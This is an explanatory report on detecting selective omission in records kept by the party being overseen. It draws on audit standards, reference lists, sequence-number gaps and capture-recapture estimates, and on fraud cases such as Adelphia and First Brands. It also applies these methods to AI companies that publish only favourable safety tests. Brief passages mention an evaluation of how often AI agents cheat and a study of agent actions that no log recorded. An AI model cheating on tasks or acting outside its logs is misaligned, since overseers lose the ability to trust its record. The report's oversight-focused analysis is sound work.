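# Detecting selective omission in records kept by the party being overseen

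## What selective omission is and why it is hard to see

Selective omission means leaving entries out of a record because of what they show. The entries that remain may all be true. The problem arises wherever one party has to judge another from evidence that the other party wrote, stored or selected. Auditors face it in company accounts, and doctors and drug regulators face it in reports of clinical trials. More recently, people assessing the safety of AI systems have faced it in the test results that AI companies publish about their own models. In this report, the record-keeper is the party that keeps the evidence about itself, and the overseer is whoever has to judge the record-keeper, such as an auditor, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a reader.

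A record is complete when it contains everything that should be in it. Judging that requires a rule for what belongs, and accountants have one. Under *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, managers who present financial statements claim, openly or by implication, that they have left out nothing that belongs there. An AI company that publishes a list of test results does not claim that the list is complete unless it says so.

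### Twenty tests, sixteen results

Suppose an AI company runs 20 safety tests on a new model, and the model fails four. The company publishes the 16 passes, with methods and scores, and does not mention the four failures. An overseer repeats all 16 published tests and gets the same scores. The published record suggests that the model passed every test, and the overseer cannot discover that it actually passed 16 out of 20 by rechecking those results.

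Everything on the overseer's checklist came from the company's own list, so there was no chance of finding a failed test. According to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from "a source in which the omitted items are included". A bigger sample of recorded items does not help. An auditor can ask every customer in the ledger to confirm what they owe and still learn nothing about debts that were never entered.

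Auditors therefore talk about the direction of a test. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, illustrates this for exam candidates with a company's sales. To check that recorded sales happened, the auditor starts from an entry in the ledger and works back to the invoice, the dispatch note and the customer's order. To check that no sale is missing, the auditor starts from the orders and works forward to the ledger. Both tests use much the same paperwork, but only the forward test can reveal a sale missing from the ledger.

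In the example, the overseer needs a list of tests from somewhere other than the published report, because checking the 16 reported tests cannot reveal the four missing ones. Perhaps an outside contractor ran the tests and sent an invoice for each. The overseer picks five of the 20 invoices at random and looks for each test in the report. The probability that all five are among the 16 reported tests is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16, or about 28%. Checking five invoices therefore gives about a 72% chance of exposing at least one missing test, and checking ten gives about a 96% chance.

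Starting from evidence outside the record can miss invented entries. If the company had made up a seventeenth pass for a test nobody ran, there would be no invoice to prompt the overseer to look for it. A full check therefore has to compare outside evidence with the record and also trace the record's entries back to outside evidence. Even when an invoice shows that a test is missing from the record, it does not show the score or why the company left the test out.

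The method also fails if the company supplies the outside list, since whoever cut the report to 16 tests can cut the list to 16 as well. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test either its completeness or the controls over it. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Asking company staff whether the information is complete is worthwhile, but the PCAOB does not accept their answers as sufficient by themselves.

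Practising auditors still get this wrong. ACCA's *Audit Monitoring Review* lists sales samples drawn from ledger reports, instead of from the originating documents, as a common deficiency. The reviewers suggest starting from sales orders or till rolls.

### Neighbouring practices

Several other practices can give an overseer the same false picture. The record-keeper does something different in each, so the traces an overseer might find also differ.

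| Practice | Example, using the same company |
|---|---|
| Selective omission | It reports the 16 passes and leaves out the four failures. |
| Falsification | It reports one of the failures as a pass. |
| Destruction | It deletes the logs of the failed tests before an inspection. |
| Late disclosure | It publishes the four failures three months after the model's launch. |
| Never running the test | It expects the model to fail a test on biological weapons, so it skips that test. |
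| Narrowing the scope | It tests the model without internet access and sells it with internet access. |
| Declared redaction | It lists all 20 tests, blacks out the details of one, and gives the reason. |

Repeating a test can expose a falsified score, but a skipped test leaves no result to check. Tracing invoices into the report will not uncover it either, so the overseer needs a list of the tests the company should have run. Without inside access, an overseer cannot tell whether a missing test was not run or just not reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 releases had a published result that the researchers could match to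 a specific model, and for 22 of those, no such result was available at launch. The figures are good evidence that disclosure is rare, but they do not distinguish companies that withheld results from companies that had none.

Fields differ on where omission becomes falsification. The US policy on research misconduct, which the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reproduces in its training material, defines falsification to include "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented". Under that policy, a scientist who published the 16 passes as the whole study could face a charge of falsification, even though every number was right.

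Securities law draws the line elsewhere. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), a US rule against securities fraud, covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification, while a pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. Investors cannot sue under the rule over a pure omission, even if another regulation required the company to speak, though the Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce its own disclosure rules. On this reasoning, a company that published nothing about its 20 tests would, a little perversely, be less exposed to investor lawsuits under the rule than one that published 16 and announced that the model had passed its safety testing.

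### Why the record-keeper holds the evidence

Starting from evidence outside the record is difficult because there may be very little of it. Evidence about an activity usually stays with whoever carries it out, and reproducing it can be expensive for an outsider. Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody repeats the process just to check the developer's account of it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them, including the model itself, the training data, internal documents, usage logs, and the computing power to run independent tests.

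More money would not solve the whole problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much of the relevant material takes expert judgment to interpret, and that people without a conflict of interest often lack access to it. Company staff have access but work under commercial pressure, and safety teams can be pressed to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Brundage and colleagues also argue that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

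Secrecy is the remaining obstacle, and it is most severe for AI systems that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot find out for themselves which of these systems exist or what they can do. To show that a law covers a system, they also need facts about it, such as how much computing power was used to train it, but they lack the authority to demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

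Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a company tests whether its models help with chemical or biological weapons might help someone build one, and Brundage and colleagues accept that developers already withhold such details for that reason. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, so far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A redaction is therefore a much smaller problem than an undisclosed omission, because the overseer knows that something is missing and who has it.

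Other gaps are innocent. Sometimes the information was never collected. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that information about how AI tools are used in real workplaces has to come from the organisations that deploy and use them, and that these organisations often do not collect it. Files also get lost, and accounting rules let companies leave out items below a threshold of importance, which accountants call materiality. Sometimes a test breaks halfway through, which is a good reason to leave it out of a report. But a company might give the same reason for dropping a test whose result it disliked, so an overseer who finds a gap still has to decide whether it is innocent.

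### Accounts, trials and AI tests

Company accounts are the oldest of the three settings. Managers keep the books, and they may leave out debts and expenses to make the company look healthier than it is. In one respect these omissions are the easiest to detect, because most transactions involve another party with its own records. An unpaid supplier still has its invoice, and auditors can check whether each amount on suppliers' statements appears in the company's ledger.

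In clinical trials, the sponsor, often the company that hopes to sell the drug, usually pays for the study and controls the data. US law requires sponsors of many trials to submit results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no results on the registry for 29.6% of the studies very probably covered by this requirement. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The percentage alone cannot prove that, because it includes results missing for any reason. It also leaves out Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people. The registry does give outsiders a list of trials to compare with the published ones, but there is no real equivalent for AI.

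AI companies' records consist mostly of evaluations and incidents. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Usually it means giving a model a set of tasks and scoring what it does. One evaluation in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests, puts AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) through 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. A developer may run an evaluation like this many times on successive versions of a model, so the figure of 20 tests understates how many results the developer can choose from. For that reason *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it. If the developer fills in the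 answer, the overseer is still relying on the party that keeps the records.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report an AI company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safety measures. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), cards cover how the developer measured performance, what it found, and which weaknesses it knows about. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that publish them. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. Developers carry out these assessments under their own safety frameworks, so they have a large say in what there is to summarise. They can also control what outsiders contribute. OpenAI makes the final decision on which of its outside testers'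 findings appear in its cards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to make their systems look good and may disclose selectively, but treats this as a general weakness of governing through disclosure that outside audits and independent tests can reduce.

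Incidents are cases in which a system caused harm or behaved in a way its developer did not intend. Many come to light only because the company reports them. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covered one such disclosure in September. Companies deserve credit for publishing these reports, but a reader can count only the incidents the company included.

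Outsiders can get around the developer's record by testing the model themselves. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new models as they come out, and commits to publishing every result. By November 2026 it had reports on 78 models. A company cannot remove a bad score from these results, but they cover only Gray Swan's own tests of released models. They would not include a failure that the developer saw in its own testing of a version it never released.

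## Listing what the record should contain

A reference list sets out what a record should contain and comes from a source the record-keeper does not control. The overseer decides what counts as an item and which period to cover, finds a source that lists such items, and looks for each one in the record.

Deciding which cases a record should contain can take some work. Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, checked a US government count of deaths during arrest against a separate FBI file. The count included suicides and accidents while the FBI file covered only homicides, so they first had to limit both to killings by state and local police. They could not have used the count alone to judge whether it was complete, because it listed only agencies that had reported a death. An agency's absence could mean either that nobody had died or that nobody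 had reported it.

### Where reference lists come from

| Source | Example for an AI company | Who controls it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparties' records | An outside tester's invoices | The tester | Tests the company ran itself |
| Registries | A public database of AI incidents | Whoever runs it or supplies its entries | Incidents nobody reported |
| Serial numbers | Numbered incident reports | Whoever issues the numbers | Unnumbered incidents and the latest reports |
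| By-products | Payments, electricity use, computing time | The supplier, or the company if it owns the equipment | Small tests, and what the resources were for |
| Legal duties | Reports that a law requires | Lawmakers and regulators | Anything the law leaves to the company's judgment |
| Earlier promises | Tests named in a published safety plan | The company, until it publishes the plan | Tests it never promised |

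A registry is a poor check on a record if the record-keeper also supplies the registry's entries. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compared neighbouring US counties and found 46% more underreported police killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. These killings were most often recorded as homicides of undetermined circumstances, so an overseer who compared only the total number of homicides would not have noticed the omission.

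Companies have less control over public databases of AI incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely on news reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so they are unlikely to include a failure that stayed inside a company.

By-products are useful because an activity creates them whether or not anyone writes it down, but they usually give only totals. A cloud-computing bill might show that a company used far more computing time than its published tests needed, but the company could have used the extra time to train a model.

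More specific by-products, such as a changed file or a sent message, are evidence of an action even if no log mentions it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, looked for such evidence by examining the state of systems after AI agents had worked on them. This method missed about two fifths of the actions, because an action that the agent later overwrote or undid left nothing behind.

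A law can specify what a record must contain but may let the record-keeper decide when the duty applies. US listed companies report significant events to investors on Form 8-K. As the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) explains, some events, such as a bankruptcy, trigger a filing automatically. A company has to report others, such as a cyberattack, only if it judges them to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very likely consider them important. An overseer who finds that a bankrupt company has filed nothing has therefore found an omission, but one who finds an unreported cyberattack still has to show that it was material.

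The record-keeper's own promises can work as a reference list if it published them before it knew the results. For example, Theodoro registered a plan for 300 runs of the main experiment, which tested a way of estimating how many agent actions the logs had missed. The analysis covers 277 runs, so anyone who reads the plan can see that 23 are missing. Theodoro explains that these runs failed integrity checks, mostly because of timing faults, and reports the result both ways. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 97.1% of the runs analysed, but in only 89.7% of the planned runs if the missing ones count as failures. Only the first figure meets the plan's criterion. Readers can't check for omissions this way if a plan is too vague, as when a safety plan promises to assess serious risks without naming any tests.

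### Gaps in serial numbers

Sequential numbers can expose a removed record without any outside list. If a company's incident reports run 101, 102, 104, the overseer can ask what happened to 103.

Journalists used this method on the federal court in Washington, D.C. In *Disappearing dockets*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a US group that defends journalists' rights, reported searching five years of the court's public list of cases and finding 469 criminal cases missing. They showed up only as gaps in the case numbers. The group noted that an ordinary sealed case keeps its number on the public list, so the public at least knows it exists.

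The gaps did not show why the court had hidden the cases. According to The Vindicator's *Probe reveals secrecy in courts*, the clerk's office confirmed to the Associated Press that the missing numbers belonged to sealed cases. An unknown number were indictments that would become public once police made an arrest. That is a good reason for temporary secrecy, but a sealed indictment leaves the same gap as a case the court never intends to reveal.

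Some removals leave no gap. Suppose a company numbers its incident reports from 1 to 100. Removing report 37 leaves a gap, but removing reports 96 to 100 leaves an unbroken run from 1 to 95. To notice, the overseer has to learn from another source that the numbers went past 95, perhaps from a customer who kept a copy of report 98. An incident that nobody numbered leaves no gap either. If the company issues the numbers itself, it can also renumber the remaining reports before handing them over.

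These blind spots can ruin an estimate. In one of Theodoro's simulations, log entries disappeared one at a time, and the total was estimated from gaps in the sequence numbers, with a correction for entries lost from the end. The estimate's 95% range contained the true total in about 94% of trials. When one action in twenty never got a number, the range contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

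### Estimating what neither list contains

A reference list usually has omissions too. If the overseer has two incomplete lists, they can use the overlap between them to estimate how many items are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have tags.

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 incidents are on both. The first list contains 20 of the 50 incidents on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different incidents, so about 60 are on neither.

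Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, give the general derivation. Let N be the true total, *a* and *b* the lengths of the lists, and *m* the number of incidents on both. The chance that an incident is on the first list is *a*/N, and the chance that it is on the second is *b*/N. If the lists are independent, the chance that it is on both is the product of the two:

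*m*/N = (*a*/N) × (*b*/N), which gives N = *ab*/*m*.

Two lists are independent if being on one makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. We cannot confirm independence from two lists alone, because they give only three counts (first list only, second list only, both) and a model that allows for dependence has four unknowns.

*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives further assumptions, including that there are no false entries and that entries are matched correctly between the lists. If the overseer failed to match five of the 20 shared incidents because the two lists described them differently, the estimate would rise from 150 to 200.

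The independence assumption usually fails because some incidents are more conspicuous than others. Here is a case where the true total is 300 and the lists are independent within each group:

| | True number | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 60 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Obscure incidents | 240 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| All incidents | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

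The overseer sees the same 60, 50 and 20 as before and again estimates 150 incidents, which is half the true total. There are 210 incidents on neither list. Almost all of the overlap comes from the conspicuous incidents, which makes both lists look more thorough than they are. If the lists specialise instead, for instance by covering different regions, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Lum and Ball report that most of the dependence they have found in practice is positive, so two-list estimates tend to be too low.

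Banks and colleagues compared two lists of killings by police in the United States, the government's and the FBI's. They found 1,681 killings on both lists, 1,939 only on the government's and 1,704 only on the FBI's. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 1,966 killings on neither list. Their own estimate, which allowed for differences between groups of cases, was 2,103, or 28% of the estimated total.

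Lum and Ball considered that too low. In 26 states, officials had relied entirely on the media to find cases for the government's list, and killings that attract press attention may well be more likely to reach the FBI too. They re-estimated the total using the dependence they had measured between lists of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria. This gave about 10,000 killings, roughly half of them on neither list. The correction depends on American records overlapping in the same way as records from those countries, so I trust its direction more than its size.

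The two main AI incident databases would have the same problem, because they probably share many news sources. A two-list estimate based on them would mostly count the incidents journalists tend to cover.

A second list is more useful when it misses different things from the first. In Theodoro's main experiment, outages hit two activity logs at the same time, so both often lost the same actions. The range estimated from those logs alone contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs analysed. Comparing the combined logs with the state the agents left the system in raised that to 269.

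### AI incidents in securities filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used the AIID as a reference list to check what listed companies tell investors. They fixed their categories and main measures before the final analysis. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of those matches. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and 8-K reports for the 12 months after it.

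Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing in enough detail to identify them. For three more, the filing described a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly identifying the incident. Chincholikar and Chawla treat the total of 7 (2.3%) as an upper bound, because a second coder disagreed with them about all three legal cases. For 278 incidents they found only general language about a similar technology or type of harm, and for the other 22 they found nothing relevant. Some of the disclosed incidents were very expensive. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for its driverless-car company, Cruise.

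To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, or roughly 20 of the 300, so a few disclosures may exist beyond the 7 they found.

The other 300 incidents are on the reference list but not in the filings. They cannot be counted as improper omissions, because Chincholikar and Chawla did not establish that any incident was material or that any company had a duty to disclose it. During the study period, the United States had no general rule requiring companies to report AI incidents. The AIID also lists harms that reached the news, and most may have been too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

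*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a larger sample. Companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the AIID was one of the paper's three sources. The paper also checked whether a company's filings, before or after each incident, had at least warned of that type of risk. The filings contained no such warning for 33% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

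Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to materiality. A faulty product can lead to lost sales or a lawsuit, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. That seems plausible to me, but they could see only what companies disclosed, so they couldn't distinguish an incident that cost the company nothing from one whose cost it kept quiet.

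## Tracing outside documents into financial records

Financial auditors have a long-established routine, called the search for unrecorded liabilities, for finding debts that a company has left out of its accounts. Much of it is tracing items from sources outside the accounts into the ledger.

### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. On 28 December it receives $400,000 of steel and records nothing. The supplier's invoice arrives on 9 January, and the company pays it on 6 February. The company already owed the money at year-end, so the debt belongs in the December accounts.

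The McGraw Hill textbook chapter *Auditing the Purchasing Process* gives several ways to find a debt like this. Auditors can take large payments from the weeks after year-end and check the date on the invoice or receiving report (the warehouse's note of what arrived and when) behind each one. The February payment would lead them back to the December delivery. If they finish their work before the company pays, they can look through the receiving reports that nobody has matched to an invoice.

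A cutoff test checks whether the company recorded its purchases and sales in the right year. As ACCA describes it, the auditor notes the last receiving reports at the year-end stock count and traces them to purchase invoices. Goods that arrived before year end should appear in that year's purchases.

The supplier has its own record of the steel. Many suppliers send monthly statements, which auditors compare with the ledger, but the company can withhold or alter any statement that passes through its office. An auditor can avoid this by sending the supplier a confirmation, a request to tell the auditor directly what the company owes. An auditor who wrote only to the suppliers with the largest recorded balances could miss the steel, because the ledger might show nothing owed to this supplier, so the textbook includes suppliers with small or zero balances. The same reasoning applies to a bank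 whose loan the company says it has repaid.

Loans, guarantees and lawsuits involve no delivery, so they produce no receiving report. Auditors instead read board minutes for signs of borrowing and ask the company's lawyers about claims against it.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments after year-end | Old bills that the company has since paid | Debts still unpaid, or paid from another company's account |
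| Unmatched receiving reports | Goods that arrived but never reached the ledger | Services, loans and any report the company threw away |
| Cutoff test | Purchases pushed into the following year | Debts that involve no delivery |
| Supplier statements | Invoices the supplier sent and the company did not record | Statements the company withholds |
| Confirmations | Debts that a supplier or lender reports directly | Lenders the auditor has never heard of, and those who do not reply |
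| Board minutes | Loans and guarantees the directors discussed | Deals that never went to the board |
| Lawyers' letters | Lawsuits and threatened claims | Matters handled by a lawyer whom nobody asked |

Auditors sometimes skip the steps most useful for finding omissions. ACCA's review of audit files found auditors checking recorded debts against invoices, which can't reveal an unrecorded debt. Some had no letter from the bank and did no other checks in its place. The reviewers suggest watching the client log in to online banking, in case an unfamiliar account appears. They also criticise auditors who treat an item as low risk because its recorded value is small, since the amount left out may be large.

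### Management's word and the current standards

Auditors also get written statements from managers, including assurances that the accounts are complete. A 1986 interpretation, reproduced in the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, held that these statements are not sufficient evidence, even when combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's internal controls. A manager who has hidden a loan has a strong incentive to sign, and an honest manager may sign without knowing about a loan that a colleague arranged.

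The PCAOB deleted the interpretation for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, but the principle remains in AS 1105, the board's current evidence standard.

The old interpretation also said that outside evidence is sometimes scarce. Casinos and some charities take much of their income in cash, and a gambler's $100 loss at a table leaves no invoice for an auditor to trace. In such cases, the interpretation said, auditors may find it hard to reduce the risk of omission far enough without relying on the company's controls.

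Confirmations are one way for auditors to reach records that outsiders hold. A new version of AS 2310, the standard on confirmations, applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the PCAOB, the standard it replaced was more than 30 years old and had barely changed since 2003. CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported that the new version keeps the requirement to confirm what customers owe the company and adds a requirement to confirm cash that third parties hold. Instead of sending confirmations, auditors can get the evidence by looking directly at information kept by a knowledgeable outside source. Neither requirement covers money the company owes, so auditors have to judge when to write to lenders and suppliers about debts.

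### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks 100 invoices at random from suppliers' own files and finds every one in the company's ledger. If a proportion *p* of all the invoices is missing from the ledger, the chance of such a clean result is about (1 − *p*)^100. To get a 95% upper limit, the auditor finds the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

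Up to about 3% of the invoices may therefore still be missing, or about 295 if the suppliers' files hold 10,000. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes a sample of about 300 invoices with none missing from the records.

The limit applies to the number of invoices, not their value. If the company left out its biggest bills, 3% of the invoices could account for half of what it owes. Auditors can reduce this problem by checking every large invoice and sampling only the small ones.

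A bigger problem arises when the files contain nothing of the kind the company is hiding. Suppose it has recorded every supplier invoice but concealed five bank loans. The auditor would not find the loans even by tracing all 10,000 invoices in the suppliers' files. The 3% limit is still correct for supplier invoices, but it does not cover the loans, which could be larger than all the invoices put together.

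### Adelphia

Adelphia was the sixth-largest cable television company in the United States. The Rigas family controlled it and also owned private companies whose finances did not appear in Adelphia's accounts. Between 1996 and 2001, Adelphia's subsidiaries and some of the family's companies took out shared lines of credit. Each borrower could draw the full amount and was liable for everything the others drew.

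The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2002) alleged that Adelphia had kept $2.28 billion of this debt out of its accounts by the end of 2001. In several quarters, staff moved debt onto the books of the family's companies without checking which company had used the money. Adelphia never told the banks, which could still demand full repayment from any of the borrowers.

Two outside documents would have shown the debt missing from Adelphia's balance sheet. The credit agreements set out the shared liability, and a confirmation from the banks would have given the total drawn, which was $3.75 billion at the end of 2000. The balance sheet included only $2.1 billion of that. The family's companies had drawn the other $1.6 billion.

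Adelphia's auditor, Deloitte, already knew about the $1.6 billion, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Gregory M. Dearlove, CPA* (2008), an opinion on the partner in charge of the audit. Deloitte staff proposed disclosing the family companies' borrowing in at least six drafts of the annual report. Adelphia's vice president of finance, James Brown, first agreed and then refused. He offered instead to state in the note that each borrower "may borrow up to the entire amount", and told the auditors that outside lawyers had approved this wording, though he had not consulted them. Dearlove didn't see how the wording improved the note, but accepted it.

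The published note disclosed that the borrowers could draw up to $3.75 billion, but not that they had already drawn all of it or that $1.6 billion was missing from Adelphia's balance sheet. Readers couldn't find these facts in the family companies' accounts because the companies did not publish them.

After a discussion of about fifteen minutes, Dearlove, the partner in charge, had also accepted that Adelphia was very unlikely to have to pay the family's share. Dearlove never checked whether the family had already pledged its assets to someone else. The credit agreements were the best outside evidence available, but in the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2005), staff alleged that Dearlove had not read them and so did not know that they made the borrowers jointly liable.

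The SEC never decided whether the $1.6 billion belonged on the balance sheet, because an administrative judge found that its enforcement staff had not proved that it did, and the staff did not appeal. The SEC did find the note materially misleading. It also found that Adelphia broke accounting rules by moving about $296 million of debt from its subsidiaries' books to those of the family's companies without repaying the debt or obtaining a release from the lenders. Confirming the debt with the lenders might have exposed those transfers, because Adelphia's bookkeeping entries did not change what the subsidiaries owed.

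For the following year's audit, according to the complaint, Adelphia went further and gave Deloitte forged paperwork, including notices suggesting that it had paid off $423 million of debt with the proceeds of selling shares and notes to the family. The notices looked like outside documents, but they came from the company. The bank could have told Deloitte directly that Adelphia had made no such repayment.

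Adelphia revealed about $2.3 billion of shared borrowing in March 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed and the SEC had issued new guidance on disclosing dealings with related parties. On a conference call that day, an analyst asked how the company was backing the debt, and managers could not answer, according to Next TV's *Debt Sinks Adelphia Stock*. The shares fell more than 18%, and Adelphia filed for bankruptcy in June. The SEC later barred Dearlove from practising before it but allowed him to reapply after four years. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, according to FindLaw's *Dearlove v. SEC* (2009).

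Adelphia's auditors found most of the debt but let the company decide how to describe it, so the case is a poor example of auditors failing to find a debt. Their deference may be related to the fact that companies pay their own auditors.

### First Brands

First Brands, a US car-parts supplier, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. According to Gelb's *First Brands* (2026), the company disclosed $6.1 billion of debt on its balance sheet and another $2.3 billion of off-balance-sheet financing. The latter involved factoring, in which a company sells its customers' unpaid invoices to a buyer, called a factor, for immediate cash.

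Prosecutors have charged the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that they deceived lenders with fake collateral, misleading accounts and assets pledged two or three times. Both pleaded not guilty, as Bloomberg Government's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026) reported. A third executive has pleaded guilty, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *First Brands* (2026).

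The indictment also describes lenders asking the company about hidden debt. Global Trade Review's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder* reports that in July 2025, James allegedly told a senior executive to reply that First Brands had no off-balance-sheet financing involving special purpose entities (separate companies set up to hold particular assets or debts). Meanwhile, the indictment says, companies linked to James had borrowed billions of dollars against First Brands' inventory (Claims Journal, 2026). The loan agreements held by those companies' lenders would have contradicted the reply, but the lenders asking about hidden debt had put their questions to First Brands.

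Factors could have tested the invoices by asking First Brands' customers what they owed. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* covers the April 2026 findings of Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, on why such checks failed. De Luca reported that First Brands sent factors spreadsheets containing falsified invoice data. The factors typically saw neither the invoices nor the company's invoice database.

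The factors did not see customers' payments either. Customers paid First Brands, which was supposed to pass the money on. This arrangement allowed First Brands to repay one factor, Leucadia, with cash from new factoring, so receiving a payment did not prove that a customer had paid an invoice. If customers had paid the factors directly, a fake invoice would have shown up as a missing payment.

First Brands executives told De Luca that European banks often extract data directly from a company's accounting system, and that European teams at Citi and BBVA turned the company down after finding problems with its information. Executives of a company accused of fraud have an interest in blaming its lenders, so their claims need some caution. With direct access, a lender could catch a spreadsheet that disagreed with the company's database, but not a fake invoice that someone had also entered in the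 database.

Even genuine invoices could mislead a factor if First Brands had sold them twice. Each buyer would have had a claim that looked valid, and only comparing lists of the invoices each had bought would have revealed the overlap. Shumaker, a law firm, describes a similar dispute over inventory that First Brands had pledged to some lenders but apparently still counted as security for others.

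It is less clear what the company's auditor, BDO, could have found. First Brands chose its auditor so that it could "do what we want", according to the examiner's findings in Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026), but De Luca said BDO's work needed further investigation. The report is interim because the money for the investigation ran out, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy*. James denies fraud and says the report identifies no document showing wrongdoing by him. The court rejected First Brands' liquidation plan in August 2026 and on 1 September moved the remaining cases to chapter 7, the part of US bankruptcy law for winding companies up, according to Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026).

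Confirmations would have been the obvious way to find the debt, but an auditor has to know which lenders to write to. Bank statements obtained directly from First Brands' banks could have identified the factors, because the company itself sent the factors money. The loans to companies linked to James would have been harder to find this way. If those companies repaid the loans from their own accounts, First Brands' bank statements might not have shown the lenders.

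## Comparing published trials with registries and regulators' files

Someone checking the published evidence on a drug often has a better starting point than an auditor looking for hidden loans, who may not know which lenders to ask. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in its application, and say in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it reports the results using those methods and gives FDA statisticians the raw data to reanalyse. Doctors mostly read about trials in journals, where companies and researchers have had much more freedom to choose what to report.

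### How the comparison works

The overseer looks for a published paper on every trial in the regulator's files or a public registry. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, searched databases and review articles, then asked the manufacturers, finally by certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps found a paper. They matched papers to trials by the drug, the doses, the number of patients, the length of the trial and the lead investigator.

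The next step is to compare each paper with the trial's plan, especially on the primary outcome, the measure that the plan names as the main test of whether the treatment works. Few of the papers identified a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues used the first comparison of drug and placebo in each paper's results.

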